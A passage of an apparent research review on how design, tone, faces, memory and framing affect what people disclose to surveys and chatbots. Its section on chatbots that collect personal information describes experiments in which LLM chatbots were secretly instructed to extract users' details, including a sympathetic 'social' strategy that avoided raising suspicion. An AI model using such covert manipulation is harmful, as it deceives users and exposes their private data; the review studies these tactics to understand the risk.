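| Experiment | People compared | Admission rates | Ratio of the two rates | Average of the ratios for each question | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: direct against indirect questions | 845 | 19% and 24% | 1.26 | 1.48 | 0.3 |
| 2: crest against devil | 136 | 17% and 28% | 1.65 | 1.98 | 0.6 |
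| 3: crest against devil, intrusive questions | 160 | 26% and 33% | 1.27 | 1.52 | 0.4 |
| 4: crest against devil, after the fish task | About 330 | 29% and 33% | 1.14 | 1.17 | 0.3 |

Each time the researchers repeated the comparison between crest and devil, they used a larger sample and found a smaller effect. This often happens, because a small experiment reaches statistical significance only if the difference is large by chance. The effect may also have shrunk because half the questions in the third experiment were tame, and because the people in the fourth were on average nine years older than those in the second and had just done another task. Still, the largest sample usually gives the most reliable estimate, which here is a difference of about four admissions per hundred questions.

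The results for individual questions were even less stable. The question about sex toys showed one of the biggest differences in the second experiment (6.2 against 21.1 per cent) but a small one in the third (17.1 against 21.4). The difference for violent sexual fantasies was small in the second experiment (18.5 against 22.5) and the largest of all in the third (14.5 against 31.0). These figures are too inconsistent to show that a casual page draws out one kind of secret more than another.

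John and colleagues could not check whether any admission was true, and a page that asks "How BAD Are U???" might encourage people to boast. The researchers offer two pieces of evidence against this. Students on the devil page said they were no more tempted to say yes falsely, and less tempted to deny things they had done. Ratings of how cool the behaviors were did not change either. But someone who has just exaggerated may not admit it a minute later, and a student can play along with a silly survey without thinking that voyeurism is cool. The researchers also point out that a false confession can do damage. An employer or a police officer who reads it cannot tell that the writer was showing off.

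### Looking for replications

A much larger European experiment nearly repeated the comparison and found no effect. Rodriguez Priego, van Bavel and Monteleone (2016) had 3,229 people in Germany, Italy, Poland and the UK try out a mock search engine in one of eight designs. The informal version had a bright yellow background, rounded buttons and the Comic Sans typeface. Afterwards everyone could answer ten questions about stigmatised behaviour. Users of the informal version disclosed no more than the others. With about 400 users per version, the experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in John's fourth experiment. Disclosure varied more with gender, age and country than with design. Men disclosed more than women, younger people more than older ones, and people in the UK more than people in Italy.

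This was a demanding and in some ways unfair test of a casual look. The yellow background belonged to the search engine, and the sensitive questions came later in the session, when its influence may have worn off. Participants had also signed a consent form, which John and colleagues had deliberately avoided. The informal version linked to a privacy notice, while the comparison version did not. If looking at a few phishing e-mails can cancel the effect of a cartoon devil, a consent form might well cancel that of Comic Sans. The two studies would then agree, but the effect would be so fragile that ordinary formalities could remove it.

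Related findings have a mixed replication record. FORRT's replication database lists one successful replication, in 2024, of *Temporary sharing prompts unrestrained disclosures that leave lasting negative impressions*, which found that people hold back less when what they share will soon disappear. In *Privacy calculus, privacy paradox, and context collapse*, Masur and Ranzini closely replicated three influential studies of why people share personal information on social networks. Only 32.5 per cent of the original effects replicated exactly, while 67.5 per cent were significant and in the original direction. Judging by this record, the devil page probably raises admissions, but by less than the second experiment suggested.

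### Typefaces and the feeling of control

*Suppressing Secrecy Through Metacognitive Ease* (2009) proposed that people reveal more unflattering things about themselves when a text is easy to read. In one of its studies, 33 Princeton students filled in a questionnaire about small failings, printed in either a clear typeface or a difficult one. If the claim were right, the clear lettering of a modern chat app would alone encourage disclosure, and a harder-to-read typeface would be a simple way to protect privacy.

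In *Is it the Typeset or the Type of Statistics*, Balebako, Péer and colleagues ran five new studies to test the claim that a harder-to-read typeface reduces disclosure. In one, 390 people answered online, and in another, 93 students used tablets. In the other three, groups of 89, 61 and 59 students answered on paper, in exact copies of the original procedure. In all but one case, the harder-to-read typeface did not reduce disclosure.

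Balebako and colleagues then looked at the statistics. The original paper had used a paired t-test, which suits scores that come in pairs, such as the same person's results before and after a treatment. The usual test for two separate groups is the independent-samples t-test. A paired test can find a reliable difference where an independent one finds none, because it ignores much of the variation between people. When Balebako and colleagues applied the paired test to all the data, only the original results supported the claim, and they concluded that the choice of test might have produced the effect. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) also found no support for a better-known idea about the same kind of lettering, that it makes people think harder. These results give designers little reason to worry about typefaces here.

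What users can do on a page may matter more than its lettering. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2010), in *Misplaced Confidences*, distinguish control over publishing information from control over who later sees it and how they use it. In three online surveys, they varied students' control over publication without giving them more control over later access or use. Students with more control over publication were more willing to publish sensitive information, even when strangers became more likely to see and use it, and those with less control were less willing, even when strangers became less likely to see it.

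Brandimarte and colleagues explain this by what people notice when they decide. Posting a photo is immediate and feels like a free choice. Any harm comes later and depends on other people, so it is easy to overlook. They compare this with Facebook's introduction of the News Feed in 2006, which gathered friends' latest activities on one page. Users protested, although their friends could already have found all of it by visiting each profile. The feed made the information easier to see and left users feeling less in control.

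Chatbot users have a lot of control of the first kind. They decide what to type and when to send it, and many apps let them delete a conversation from the list on the screen. But users can't learn from these controls what the company keeps. If the result holds for chat, a well-made delete button could lead people to disclose more, whether or not it erases anything from the company's servers.

### Phones

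Melumad and Meyer's *Full Disclosure* reports that people also disclose more on a phone than on a computer, based on three large field studies and two controlled experiments. The difference appeared in social media posts, restaurant reviews, answers to open survey questions, and responses to online advertisements that requested personal information. According to a press release quoted in ArnoldIT's *Smartphones* (2020), posts and reviews written on phones more often used the first person, expressed negative emotions, and mentioned family and friends. The release also reports that people on phones were more willing to give an advertiser details such as their phone number and income.

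The advertising result is useful because the stakes are different. Using a phone seems to increase disclosure of dull facts that a fraudster can use, such as a phone number or an income, as well as mildly intimate but harmless remarks, such as a sad comment in a restaurant review.

In the field studies, someone might write from a phone at a bar on Saturday and from a computer at work on Monday, so the company, the hour and the mood differ along with the device. The two experiments address this problem, and their results agree. Melumad and Meyer give two reasons for the difference. Many people find their phones comforting, and people using a phone tend to focus narrowly on what they are doing. The second reason fits the results of *The impact of different forms of cognitive scarcity on online privacy disclosure*, a randomised experiment with 969 people in the UK, in which mental tiredness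 and having to hold things in memory both made people disclose more. People with little attention to spare probably think less about who might read their answers.

If people disclose more on phones because they feel comfortable using them, they should be most open with a chatbot on their own phone and less so on a borrowed one, and the effect should depend on habit. If narrow attention is the cause, any small screen would have the same effect, and a tired person late at night would be especially unguarded.

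Melumad and Meyer (2020), in *Why Smartphones Are Digital Truth Serum*, suggest that firms may learn more about what customers really want by following what they say on their phones, and they advise customers to keep this in mind. The phrase "truth serum" overstates the finding, however. Wharton Human-AI Research warns in a summary that deeper disclosure on a phone is not necessarily truthful or accurate. John and colleagues also left open whether what people disclosed was true.

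### Video, audio, chat and e-mail

Phones also let people talk instead of type. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey* (Oates, Crichton and colleagues, 2022) grew out of an earlier project, in which two of the researchers built a secure, anonymous chat system for interviewing people about embarrassing purchases. Many participants gave their names or personal e-mail addresses anyway, so the team wanted to know whether the channel made any difference.

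Oates and colleagues randomly assigned people to an interview by video, audio, chat or e-mail, or to a written survey with no interviewer. They designed one version of the chat to make people feel identifiable, and in it the interviewer called people by name if they had given one. The questions, which came from Moon's earlier work on disclosure to computers, began with free time and went on to attitudes to death, sexual fantasies and guilt. After 154 interviews, the researchers noticed some differences in rapport, disclosure and anonymity, but found little evidence that the channel changed what people said.

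With only 18 to 26 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences (d of about 0.9), so it would almost certainly have missed an effect like those in John's experiments. The results on who took part are clearer. To be eligible, people had to accept every type of interview, and most of the 1,240 who answered the first questionnaire were ineligible, most often because they refused video or audio or did not want to be recorded. Even among eligible people, fewer completed the video and audio interviews. So those who would have felt most exposed on camera had mostly left before the comparison began. A channel can affect disclosure by driving people away as well as by making them guarded, and an experiment that requires everyone to accept every channel will miss most of the effect of people leaving.

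Speech also reveals things that people don't choose to disclose. The American Marketing Association's *How Voice Technology Influences What We Reveal About Ourselves*, a summary of a study of voice technology, concludes that talking to a device can either increase or decrease disclosure. It argues for stronger privacy protection because recordings capture tone of voice and background sounds. A user who says "I'm fine" in a slurred voice, with a child crying nearby, discloses more than one who types the same words.

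### What carries over to a chat window

People admit more when nothing reminds them of privacy, and this is the finding most likely to hold for chatbots. Most users accept a chatbot's terms once, when they sign up. When they type something sensitive months later, they usually see no privacy reminder like the phishing e-mails. The casual look of a page alone probably adds little to disclosure, with a d of about 0.3 at most, and the European result is compatible with no effect.

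The best-known chatbots also don't look much like the devil page. Their screens are mostly plain, so they must feel casual largely because of how they talk and the phone they run on. Students gave similar answers on the plain page and the crest page, which suggests that adding a hospital's logo to a chatbot might not make patients much more guarded. But the students already knew who was running their survey, whereas a patient can learn from a logo that the hospital will see the conversation.

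The reasons for disclosing in John's experiment don't carry over well to chatbots. The students got a candy bar whether or not they were honest, and a small nudge can matter a lot to someone with no other reason to answer either way. A person with chest pain who has taken cocaine has a strong reason to tell a chatbot about the cocaine, whatever the page looks like. Design may matter more for details they could leave out, such as who supplied the drug or who else was there.

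Yes-or-no answers also show little about how deeply people disclose. Two students who tick yes to cheating on a partner count equally in the admission rate, even if one is thinking of a kiss and the other of a five-year affair. In a chat, the second student might start by mentioning only a kiss. A web form would then move to its next question, but a chatbot replies to what the student wrote, and its reply can make the rest of the story easier or harder to tell.

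## Experiments on how a chatbot presents itself and talks

A chatbot can be chatty or businesslike, and it can have a name, a face or stories about itself. Designers usually change several of these features at once. *Can you tell me about yourself?* (Liu, Xu and Yao, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people worried less about privacy with a chatbot that had a human name, a cartoon picture and casual language than with a plain one. Because the features were combined, the experiment can't show which of them helped, or whether one did harm that the others made up for. Other researchers have varied the features separately, and their results are less favourable to the casual, human-like chatbot.

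### Formal and casual wording

*Does Chatbot Language Formality Affect Users' Self-Disclosure?* (2022) reports two experiments on tone. Cox's (2024) thesis, *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging*, describes them more fully. In the first experiment, 187 people in the US looked at a screenshot of a chatbot talking to a customer about financial products. The chatbot wrote either casually or formally, and ended by asking for the customer's income, credit score or medical history. Participants rated how likely they would be to give it that information themselves.

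Tone made no difference to these ratings. On a seven-point scale, people's likelihood of sharing their medical history averaged 3.51 with the casual chatbot and 3.48 with the formal one. The kind of information mattered far more, with averages of 5.21 for income and 4.39 for a credit score. But when the chatbot asked for a medical history, people rated the formal one as more competent (5.40 against 4.56) and its tone as much more appropriate (5.72 against 4.26). The two chatbots got similar ratings when they asked about income and credit scores, though one person found the casual one "too jovial and colloquial for such a topic" and said that the same style would be fine for buying clothes.

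This is a weak test of disclosure because nobody disclosed anything. Only about 30 people saw each combination of tone and request, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

In the second experiment, 156 people chatted with a casual or formal chatbot about flossing their teeth. Both versions used identical wording to ask how often people flossed, what made flossing difficult and what might help. Only the text leading up to the questions differed. Two coders who did not know which chatbot each person had used graded the answers. On the question about difficulties, someone who replied "yes" got the lowest grade, while someone who explained that they had to hide the floss from their child got the highest.

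Among the 112 people who did not floss every day, those who used the formal chatbot gave more specific answers about their difficulties and more practical ideas for dealing with them. Answers to both chatbots averaged just under 20 words. The difference was mostly that the formal chatbot got fewer useless answers. Cox's thesis suggests that people match the effort they see in a conversation, and that casual wording looks like less effort. People rated the casual chatbot as warmer (5.31 against 4.71), but they didn't enjoy it more and weren't keener to continue.

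The statistical evidence for better answers is modest (p-values of about 0.04), and flossing isn't a sensitive topic. Specific answers aren't necessarily deep, but they can reveal facts that nobody asked for, such as that there is a small child in the house.

Earlier studies found that casual chatbots collect better survey answers. According to Cox's thesis, those studies compared casual chatbots with ordinary survey forms rather than with formal chatbots, so they may show only that people prefer a conversation to a form. The thesis also cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which two chatbots conducted job interviews. When the stakes were high, people were more willing to confide in the chatbot with a serious, assertive personality.

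### Names and purposes

Liu and colleagues kept the conversation the same and changed the chatbot's name and purpose. They showed 299 people a sample chat with "Sam", "Assistant No.1" or "Chatbot". They told some participants that the chatbot gave professional health advice and the others that it offered companionship and social support. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to share 20 pieces of information with it, including their age, address, weight, mental state and personal life.

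People were more willing to disclose to the health adviser (6.49) than to the companion (5.91), a difference of about d = 0.3. The name had no effect in either role, but this is weak evidence about human-like names because people barely noticed them. Another 82 people had failed a check that asked them to recall the name, and those who passed did not think "Sam" was any more human than "Chatbot".

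The effect of purpose is more surprising, because we might expect people to confide most in something like a friend. Liu and colleagues suggest that a companion creates more social pressure, and that the benefits of confiding in one are unclear at a first meeting. A simpler reason may be that a health adviser has an obvious use for information about someone's weight and mental state, while it is hard to see why a new companion would need it. In another experiment that Cox's thesis reviews, Ng and colleagues found that people were more willing to share information with a factual financial chatbot than with a human-like one, although the human-like one had more social presence.

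All these people were judging a chatbot they had only read about. IWM, a research institute in Tübingen, is running a more realistic comparison called *What users choose to share*, in which people talk to either a formal, expert-like chatbot or a supportive, partner-like one, in both emotional and cognitive conversations. The project is due to finish in December 2026 and should show whether the expert-like chatbot keeps its advantage when people want to talk about feelings.

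### Faces

Researchers first studied the effect of faces by using talking interviewers on a screen. *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* (Conrad, Schober and colleagues, 2015) summarises an experiment by Lind and colleagues that included questions about alcohol, drugs and sex. People disclosed more to a computer with a voice and no face than to a human interviewer. Adding an animated face removed most or all of that difference. On some questions, people disclosed less to a face that moved a lot than to one that moved little.

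Conrad and colleagues' own experiment, in which 73 people answered harmless questions about housing, work and shopping, suggests a reason. People smiled and nodded more at the livelier face, although they rated it less natural. They were being polite to it and may also have wanted to make a good impression, as the fear-of-judgment account would predict.

A still picture beside a text chat may work differently. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, Stock, Schlögl and Groth (2023) had 178 people, mostly aged 18 to 35, answer a chatbot's questions in private. The chatbot appeared with a slightly stylised photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or no picture. Four of the questions were open-ended and covered what people liked doing with those closest to them, what they disliked about their looks, what scared them most, and why they loved a particular person. The researchers counted the words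 in each answer and graded its depth by signs such as shame, sensitive details and admissions of failure.

The photo made a difference only to the question about fear. People who saw it gave deeper answers to that question than those who saw the robot (d of about 0.6) or no picture (about 0.4), and their answers were also longer. If a face generally helped people open up, it should also have affected what they said about their looks. The four significant results are not independent, because they all involve the same answers from the 60 people who saw the photo, and longer answers have more room for sensitive details. A few people with a lot to say about their fears could have produced all four results.

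In the same experiment, people who saw the photo also reported giving up their seat to strangers more often than people who saw no picture. Because the experiment assigned pictures at random, the photo probably made people describe themselves more favourably. It might have encouraged them to talk about fear for a similar reason, if admitting to a fear felt friendly.

### A chatbot that talks about itself

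In Moon's experiments on reciprocity, people gave more intimate answers to a computer's personal question when the computer first revealed facts about itself. These were facts about a machine, and people didn't have to believe that it had feelings to respond this way.

*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) reviews mixed results from chatbots that talk about themselves. Some encouraged people to share deeper thoughts over time, while others unsettled their users. In one study, a chatbot that talked about itself without offering emotional support did not help people with stress.

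Jang and colleagues suspected that the results differed because researchers had only compared chatbots that disclosed something with chatbots that disclosed nothing. In their experiment, 193 Korean students had a short counselling session with a chatbot called Cure. Its picture was either a photo of a woman or a faceless robotic device. It presented the same material as plain facts, as a painful experience that someone else had described to it, or as a painful experience of its own. The students then rated how close they felt to Cure on a seven-point scale.

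| What Cure talked about | Closeness with the machine picture | Closeness with the photo |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 3.25 | 2.90 |
| Someone else's painful experience | 4.21 | 3.35 |
| Its own painful experience | 3.45 | 4.11 |

With the photo, students felt closest to Cure when it claimed to have suffered itself. With the machine picture, they felt closest when it passed on someone else's story, and most of that gain in closeness disappeared when it claimed to have suffered itself. They did not find this claim any more inappropriate with the machine picture than with the photo. Jang and colleagues conclude that people don't expect machines to feel, so a machine that talks about its pain seems wrong even when its words would suit the occasion.

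The highest score in the machine column needs some caution because it comes from 31 students, after the researchers removed 21 others from that group. They did so because many responses had arrived within a short time and looked unlike the rest. Students could reply only by clicking ready-made answers, so the experiment measured closeness and trust but could not show whether anyone would have disclosed more. It also did not test a chatbot without a picture, which is how most people encounter one.

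Cure gained closeness by repeating what someone had told it during its counselling work. This is odd, because a cautious client might wonder whether Cure would repeat their story too. The students seem to have taken it as a sign of experience, or at least not to have held it against Cure.

### Chatbots that try to collect personal information

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, measured what people actually disclosed when a chatbot tried to find out about them. In this randomised trial, 502 people each talked to one of 12 chatbots about whatever they liked. The chatbots combined three language models with four ways of behaving:

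- The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect anything.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal details.
- The help-first chatbot answered the person's question before asking, because people often trade privacy for a benefit.
- The social chatbot also helped and asked, but it added sympathy and reassurance, told short stories about other people's experiences, and promised confidentiality.

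Participants knew only that the study was about their experience of a chatbot. The researchers explained the real purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data. Software then counted instances of 103 kinds of personal information in the conversations. A researcher who checked 60 of the conversations by hand mostly agreed with the software.

The ordinary chatbots obtained almost no personal information. The direct and help-first chatbots obtained the most, with no reliable difference between them. The social chatbots fell in between. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions or income.

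Zhan and colleagues nevertheless call the social strategy the most effective, because it obtained much more personal information than an ordinary chatbot without making people wary. People thought the direct and help-first chatbots were riskier and asked for too much. They trusted the social chatbot about as much as the ordinary one, and found its questions just as relevant and justified.

People also lied less to the social chatbots than to the direct or help-first ones. After the chat, participants reported whether they had given any false details. The researchers checked some of these reports against what participants had told the recruitment website and confirmed 40 cases of false information. Of these, 16 involved a direct chatbot, 17 a help-first one, 4 a social one and 3 an ordinary one. The ordinary chatbots rarely asked for details, so people had little occasion to lie to them. The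 social chatbots asked about as often as the direct and help-first ones, which makes that comparison fairer. Some people were open about their caution. One gave the name Josh and added that it was "fictitious for safety reasons".

The totals therefore overstate how much accurate information the pushier chatbots collected. An identity thief would be better off with four true details than with six that include two invented ones, especially if the thief couldn't tell which were invented.

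The conversations suggest why the social chatbot seemed less risky. One person told a help-first chatbot that they were thinking of changing jobs because the pay was low and they felt awkward with their colleagues. It asked what had happened with the colleagues, then for the person's name and age. The person had expected questions about their skills and had to repeat the original request. Another person, talking to a direct chatbot, said, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Signs of discomfort appeared in 33.6 per cent of conversations with direct chatbots and 19 per cent with help-first ones. Nobody reported discomfort with the social chatbot, which usually asked about whatever the person had just brought up.

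A few people found the chatbot's stories about similar experiences "inauthentic" or unnecessary, and one told it that it was just an AI and didn't need the information. Nobody complained about its supportive manner. Students in Jang's experiment reacted differently to second-hand stories, but they knew they were talking to a counsellor, whose work would give it stories to tell.

The trial can't show which part of the social strategy worked, because the researchers did not separately test its sympathy, relevant questions, stories and promise of confidentiality. The trial also had no chatbot that was sympathetic but didn't try to collect information. The large difference between the ordinary chatbots and the rest therefore shows mainly that people answer questions. The results for the three language models support this. The largest model often asked several questions in a row and obtained the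 most information. One of the smaller models tended to stop asking after the first few exchanges and obtained the least.

Counting the details people disclose also gives blunt questions an advantage. Someone who gives a name, an age and a city has disclosed three things, while a long account of an unhappy marriage might count as one or two. The social chatbot may therefore have drawn out deeper disclosures even though it collected fewer details, but this is a guess because the trial did not grade depth.

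Zhan and colleagues later asked another 50 people to fill in a form, supposedly to personalise a chatbot they were about to use. Only 12 gave any information, and the three who completed every field gave false details. In the two groups the researchers chose for comparison from the main trial, at least 93 per cent of people had disclosed something. People also gave fuller answers in the chats. One person who wanted advice about a honeymoon explained that the couple had met at 16 and that her mother still opposed the marriage. The most anyone volunteered on the form was a remark such as "I like country music".

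But the form was much easier to refuse. The researchers told people they could leave it blank and gave them a button to skip it, whereas ignoring a question in the chat meant snubbing a partner who had just been helpful. They also recruited the form group separately, so it may have differed from the randomly assigned groups. The result suggests that asking within a conversation strongly encourages disclosure, but a form that made people dismiss each question individually might have drawn more disclosure than this one did.

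The trial covered one conversation per person, on a university's system, with people who were paid to take part and may have trusted the researchers. It also used models much weaker than today's. In a smaller experiment by a different team, *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), 84 people used chatbots that were secretly trying to obtain private information. As in the larger trial, people did not notice the manipulation. They also rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy, so feeling at ease with a chatbot doesn't show that it isn't collecting private information.

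### What people mean when they call a chatbot empathetic

The trial's participants talked to their chatbot once, whereas Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans about the chatbots they used in everyday life. Most did not believe a chatbot could care about them or share their feelings, but they still found it empathetic when it understood their situation in depth, responded kindly and without judgement, or gave them useful help.

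Almost all users said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. One had talked to a chatbot at length about the death of her father. Another said the chatbot recognised reasons for his feelings that he had not mentioned, which made him more willing to explain past events. These users describe something closer to being understood than to having company. A chatbot does not have to be human-like for users to share more with it in this way.

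The users disagreed about whether it helps that a chatbot has no feelings. One found it easier to share personal things with a program because there was no one to be embarrassed in front of. Another said she would be less open about her trauma if the chatbot seemed too robotic. Such opposite reactions could cancel out in an experiment.

Sympathy also made some people suspicious. When a chatbot failed at a task and then acknowledged the user's frustration, one user felt it was "skipping over the issue" and called this manipulative. Another said the same kind of response made her less open. Most people wanted little empathy when looking up facts or working, and more when the subject was personal. These reactions resemble the complaints about the casual insurance-style chatbot and the help-first chatbot that asked for a name, which also did things the user's problem did not call for.

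More worryingly, one user expected a chatbot designed for empathy to protect his data better than a general one like ChatGPT, and said he would therefore tell it more. But he can't tell from a chatbot's manner where his words are stored. Others worried about this unprompted, but most of the 21 users took no steps to protect their privacy during such conversations.

Cao and colleagues interviewed only people who had already found a chatbot empathetic, so they missed anyone who had been put off from the start. The users also explained their own behaviour from memory. Someone who spent an hour telling a chatbot about a bereavement may credit its empathy, when the main reason was that they badly needed to talk.

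### Warmth, informality and relevance

The table lists the main comparisons. Only two of the studies in it graded or counted what people told a chatbot about themselves in ways that come close to measuring depth or breadth.

| Study | Cue | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does Chatbot Language Formality Affect Users’ Self-Disclosure?*, first experiment | Casual or formal wording | Stated likelihood of disclosing | No difference, but formal wording seemed more competent and appropriate for medical history |
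| The same, second experiment | Casual or formal wording | Quality of answers about flossing | More specific and practical answers to the formal chatbot |
| Liu and colleagues | Name and purpose | Stated willingness to disclose | Higher for a health adviser than for a companion; no effect of name |
| Lind and colleagues, as Conrad and colleagues report | Voice with or without a face | Answers to sensitive questions | More disclosure than to a human only without a face |
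| Stock and colleagues | Photo, robot or no picture | Depth and length of written answers | Deeper and longer with the photo, on one question of four |
| Jang and colleagues | Picture and talk about itself | Closeness and trust | Claims of its own pain helped with a photo but not with a machine picture |
| Zhan and colleagues | Ways of asking for information | Number of personal details, false details and perceived risk | Most details to direct and help-first chatbots; fewer lies and less perceived risk with the social one |
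| Cao and colleagues | Perceived empathy | Users' own accounts | More sharing when they felt understood, suspicion when sympathy replaced help |

Casual wording did not increase disclosure in any of these experiments, and a human appearance increased it for only one question. The results make more sense if people judge whether the chatbot's behaviour suits their purpose in talking to it. A formal tone suits a request for a medical history. In a conversation about a bad job, a question about colleagues is fitting, but a request for the person's age is not, even if the chatbot asks politely.

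People don't always hear slang as warmth, though designers often use slang and exclamation marks to make a chatbot friendlier. In the 2022 experiment with screenshots, participants rated the casual and formal chatbots almost equally warm when the chatbots asked for a medical history (4.85 and 4.83). One participant described the formal chatbot as "patient and warm", but still not as something to trust with medical records online.

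A man who drinks a bottle of vodka a day asks a chatbot whether he can just stop. If it asks how long he has been drinking this much and whether he has ever had a seizure, he can see why the questions are relevant and will probably answer truthfully. But he can't tell what the company will do with his answers. If the chatbot then asks, in the same kind tone, whether his drinking has caused trouble at work, he may well tell it where he works.

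## Trials over days and weeks: memory and repeated contact

If the man with the vodka opens the same chatbot the next night, it may ask how his first day without a drink went, or it may greet him as a new user. Either way, he has already typed his secret once and nothing bad has happened. Users may grow more open with a chatbot over time because it remembers them, or simply because they keep coming back. Memory and repeated contact usually go together in everyday use. To separate their effects, researchers have to bring everyone back and give only some people a chatbot that remembers.

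### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you*, a trial Google DeepMind reported in September 2026, compared chatbots that had different information about their users. The 992 people in the analysis talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot started afresh each time, while another's received a summary of all earlier sessions. A third group's chatbot kept no memory of the sessions but received a profile of the user, based on a long questionnaire that all participants had filled in beforehand about their personality, politics, health and recent life events. The researchers preregistered the trial, recording their main questions and tests before they ran it.

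The table shows how much each measure rose from one session to the next.

| Measure | Rise per session without memory (d) | Additional rise with memory (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| How intimate or deep people said the talk was | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Personal statements counted in their messages | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Willingness to act on that day's advice | 0.08 | 0.02 |

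Every figure in the middle column is statistically significant, but in the last column only those for the counted statements are. These values of d look larger than they would in a one-off experiment because the researchers divided by the variation left within each person's answers, which is smaller than the variation between people.

Participants rated closeness by choosing one of seven pictures in which circles for themselves and the AI overlapped to different degrees. Without memory, closeness rose by about 0.6 of a picture between the first day and the fifth. Averaged over the week, it was 4.18 with memory and 4.16 without. On the last day, participants also rated how much they had revealed overall, including things they felt guilty about and their deepest feelings, and again memory made no difference (d = 0.00). Participants did notice the personalisation. Those with memory rated their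 chatbot as much more tailored to them than the control group did (d = 0.67), and those with a profile rated it higher still (d = 0.79).

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result over a longer period. Nearly 2,000 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and half of them had a chatbot with memory. Asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the others. Yet memory had almost no effect on how much people liked the chatbot or how attached they became to it. It did shift their view of the chatbot slightly from tool toward friend, by 3 points out of 100.

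In two large trials, memory added little to how close people felt. The evidence that coming back makes people open up is less clear than it appears in the table, because the topics in the DeepMind trial also became more personal, apparently in the same order for everyone. On the first day, people described what they valued in a healthy relationship. On the fourth they recalled a time when someone had hurt them, and on the fifth they planned a difficult conversation with someone they knew. A conversation about a past hurt would probably seem deeper than one about ideals even if it came first.

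Attitudes changed along with behaviour. By the end of the week, people in all three groups found it more acceptable to share intimate information with an AI. This view shifted by 0.74 points, more than their views on seeking friendship (0.47), care (0.45) or advice (0.17) from an AI. But the trial had no group that spent the week without a chatbot, and participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

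The rise in closeness may not last either. Kirk and colleagues waited until the end of the first week to ask people how connected and understood they felt. By then, people had had about as many sessions as in the whole DeepMind trial. Those feelings then fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. The two trials used different chatbots and questions, but together they suggest closeness may grow for some days and then fade.

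### More statements, but perhaps no more depth

In the DeepMind trial, only the count of self-disclosing statements suggested that memory affects disclosure. A language model split participants' writing into single statements and counted those that revealed a feeling, an opinion, a personal experience or a fact about the writer. The average count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without (d = 0.25). After correction for multiple comparisons, this difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.052). The count also rose significantly faster with memory (p = 0.011), but this analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to it in advance. When researchers examine many exploratory results, some will be significant by chance.

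If the effect is real, people told the remembering chatbot more without reporting that their conversations were any deeper. The researchers suggest that people may not notice how much they share. A simpler possibility is that participants said more at the same depth and answered accurately, since the daily question asked whether the conversation was intimate or deep, while the count measured quantity. The additional statements were mostly opinions and personal experiences. A remark that a film was terrible counts as an opinion, and is unlikely to harm anyone if it leaks. The chatbot's memory may also give people more to report. For example, someone who described a quarrel with her sister on Tuesday can say on Wednesday that the sister has phoned.

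The designers instructed this chatbot to use earlier conversations to shape its suggestions without mentioning that it had a record of them. Participants did not find it creepier than the control chatbot or regret their disclosures more. They might have felt differently if it had quoted their earlier words back to them.

### A stranger and a companion

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, had a chatbot tell people explicitly whether it would remember them. In the study, 127 people in the US chatted twice, about a day apart and usually for three or four minutes. Half talked to a chatbot that introduced itself as a friendly stranger and said it would forget everything, which it said would help it to "remain judgement free". The other half talked to a "friendly companion" that said it would remember them and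 get to know them better, and that displayed the first conversation above the second.

In one session the chatbot asked about harmless facts, such as favourite books and recent cooking, and in the other it asked about loneliness, friendships and painful losses. Cox and colleagues randomised the order of the sessions, and the order affected the results. The table gives people's average comfort with disclosing, on a seven-point scale.

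| Topic and session | "Stranger" | "Companion" |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, first session | 5.92 | 5.20 |
| Loneliness, second session | 6.04 | 5.87 |
| Hobbies, first session | 5.66 | 5.88 |
| Hobbies, second session | 6.11 | 5.69 |

Only the difference in the top row is significant. It is moderately large (d of about 0.6), but the estimate is imprecise because each group had only about 32 people. When people began with hobbies and talked about loneliness the next day, they were about as comfortable with the companion as with the stranger, and they enjoyed the second conversation more with the companion (5.70 against 4.77). One of them said that talking about books and music first had made it easier to open up. This order is consistent with social penetration theory.

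That theory can't explain the top row. If people opened up only because they felt close, the stranger should have done worse, since it offered no shared past and no future. The people who discussed loneliness with it at first contact averaged lower on the overlapping circles than those who did so with the companion (2.15 against 2.91), though Cox and colleagues report no reliable difference in closeness between the two chatbots. Yet they were more comfortable. Something other than closeness must have made disclosure easier, and several participants said what it was. One wrote, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info". Another liked knowing that the conversation would not become gossip among people they both knew.

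Cox and colleagues compare this to confiding in a stranger on a train. Such anonymity works immediately, whereas closeness takes time to build, which would explain why the stranger had an advantage only when the hard questions came first. This might also be why memory made so little difference in the larger trials, if the closeness it adds roughly cancels out the anonymity it takes away, although neither trial tested this.

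The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and only the companion's 5.20 stands apart from the other figures in the table. It may be that the promise to remember made people uneasy and the promise to forget had no effect. The stranger also said it would not judge, which could have helped by itself. People reported comfort, which is not the same as disclosing. They wrote somewhat more to the stranger about loneliness (86 words against 73), but chance could explain the difference.

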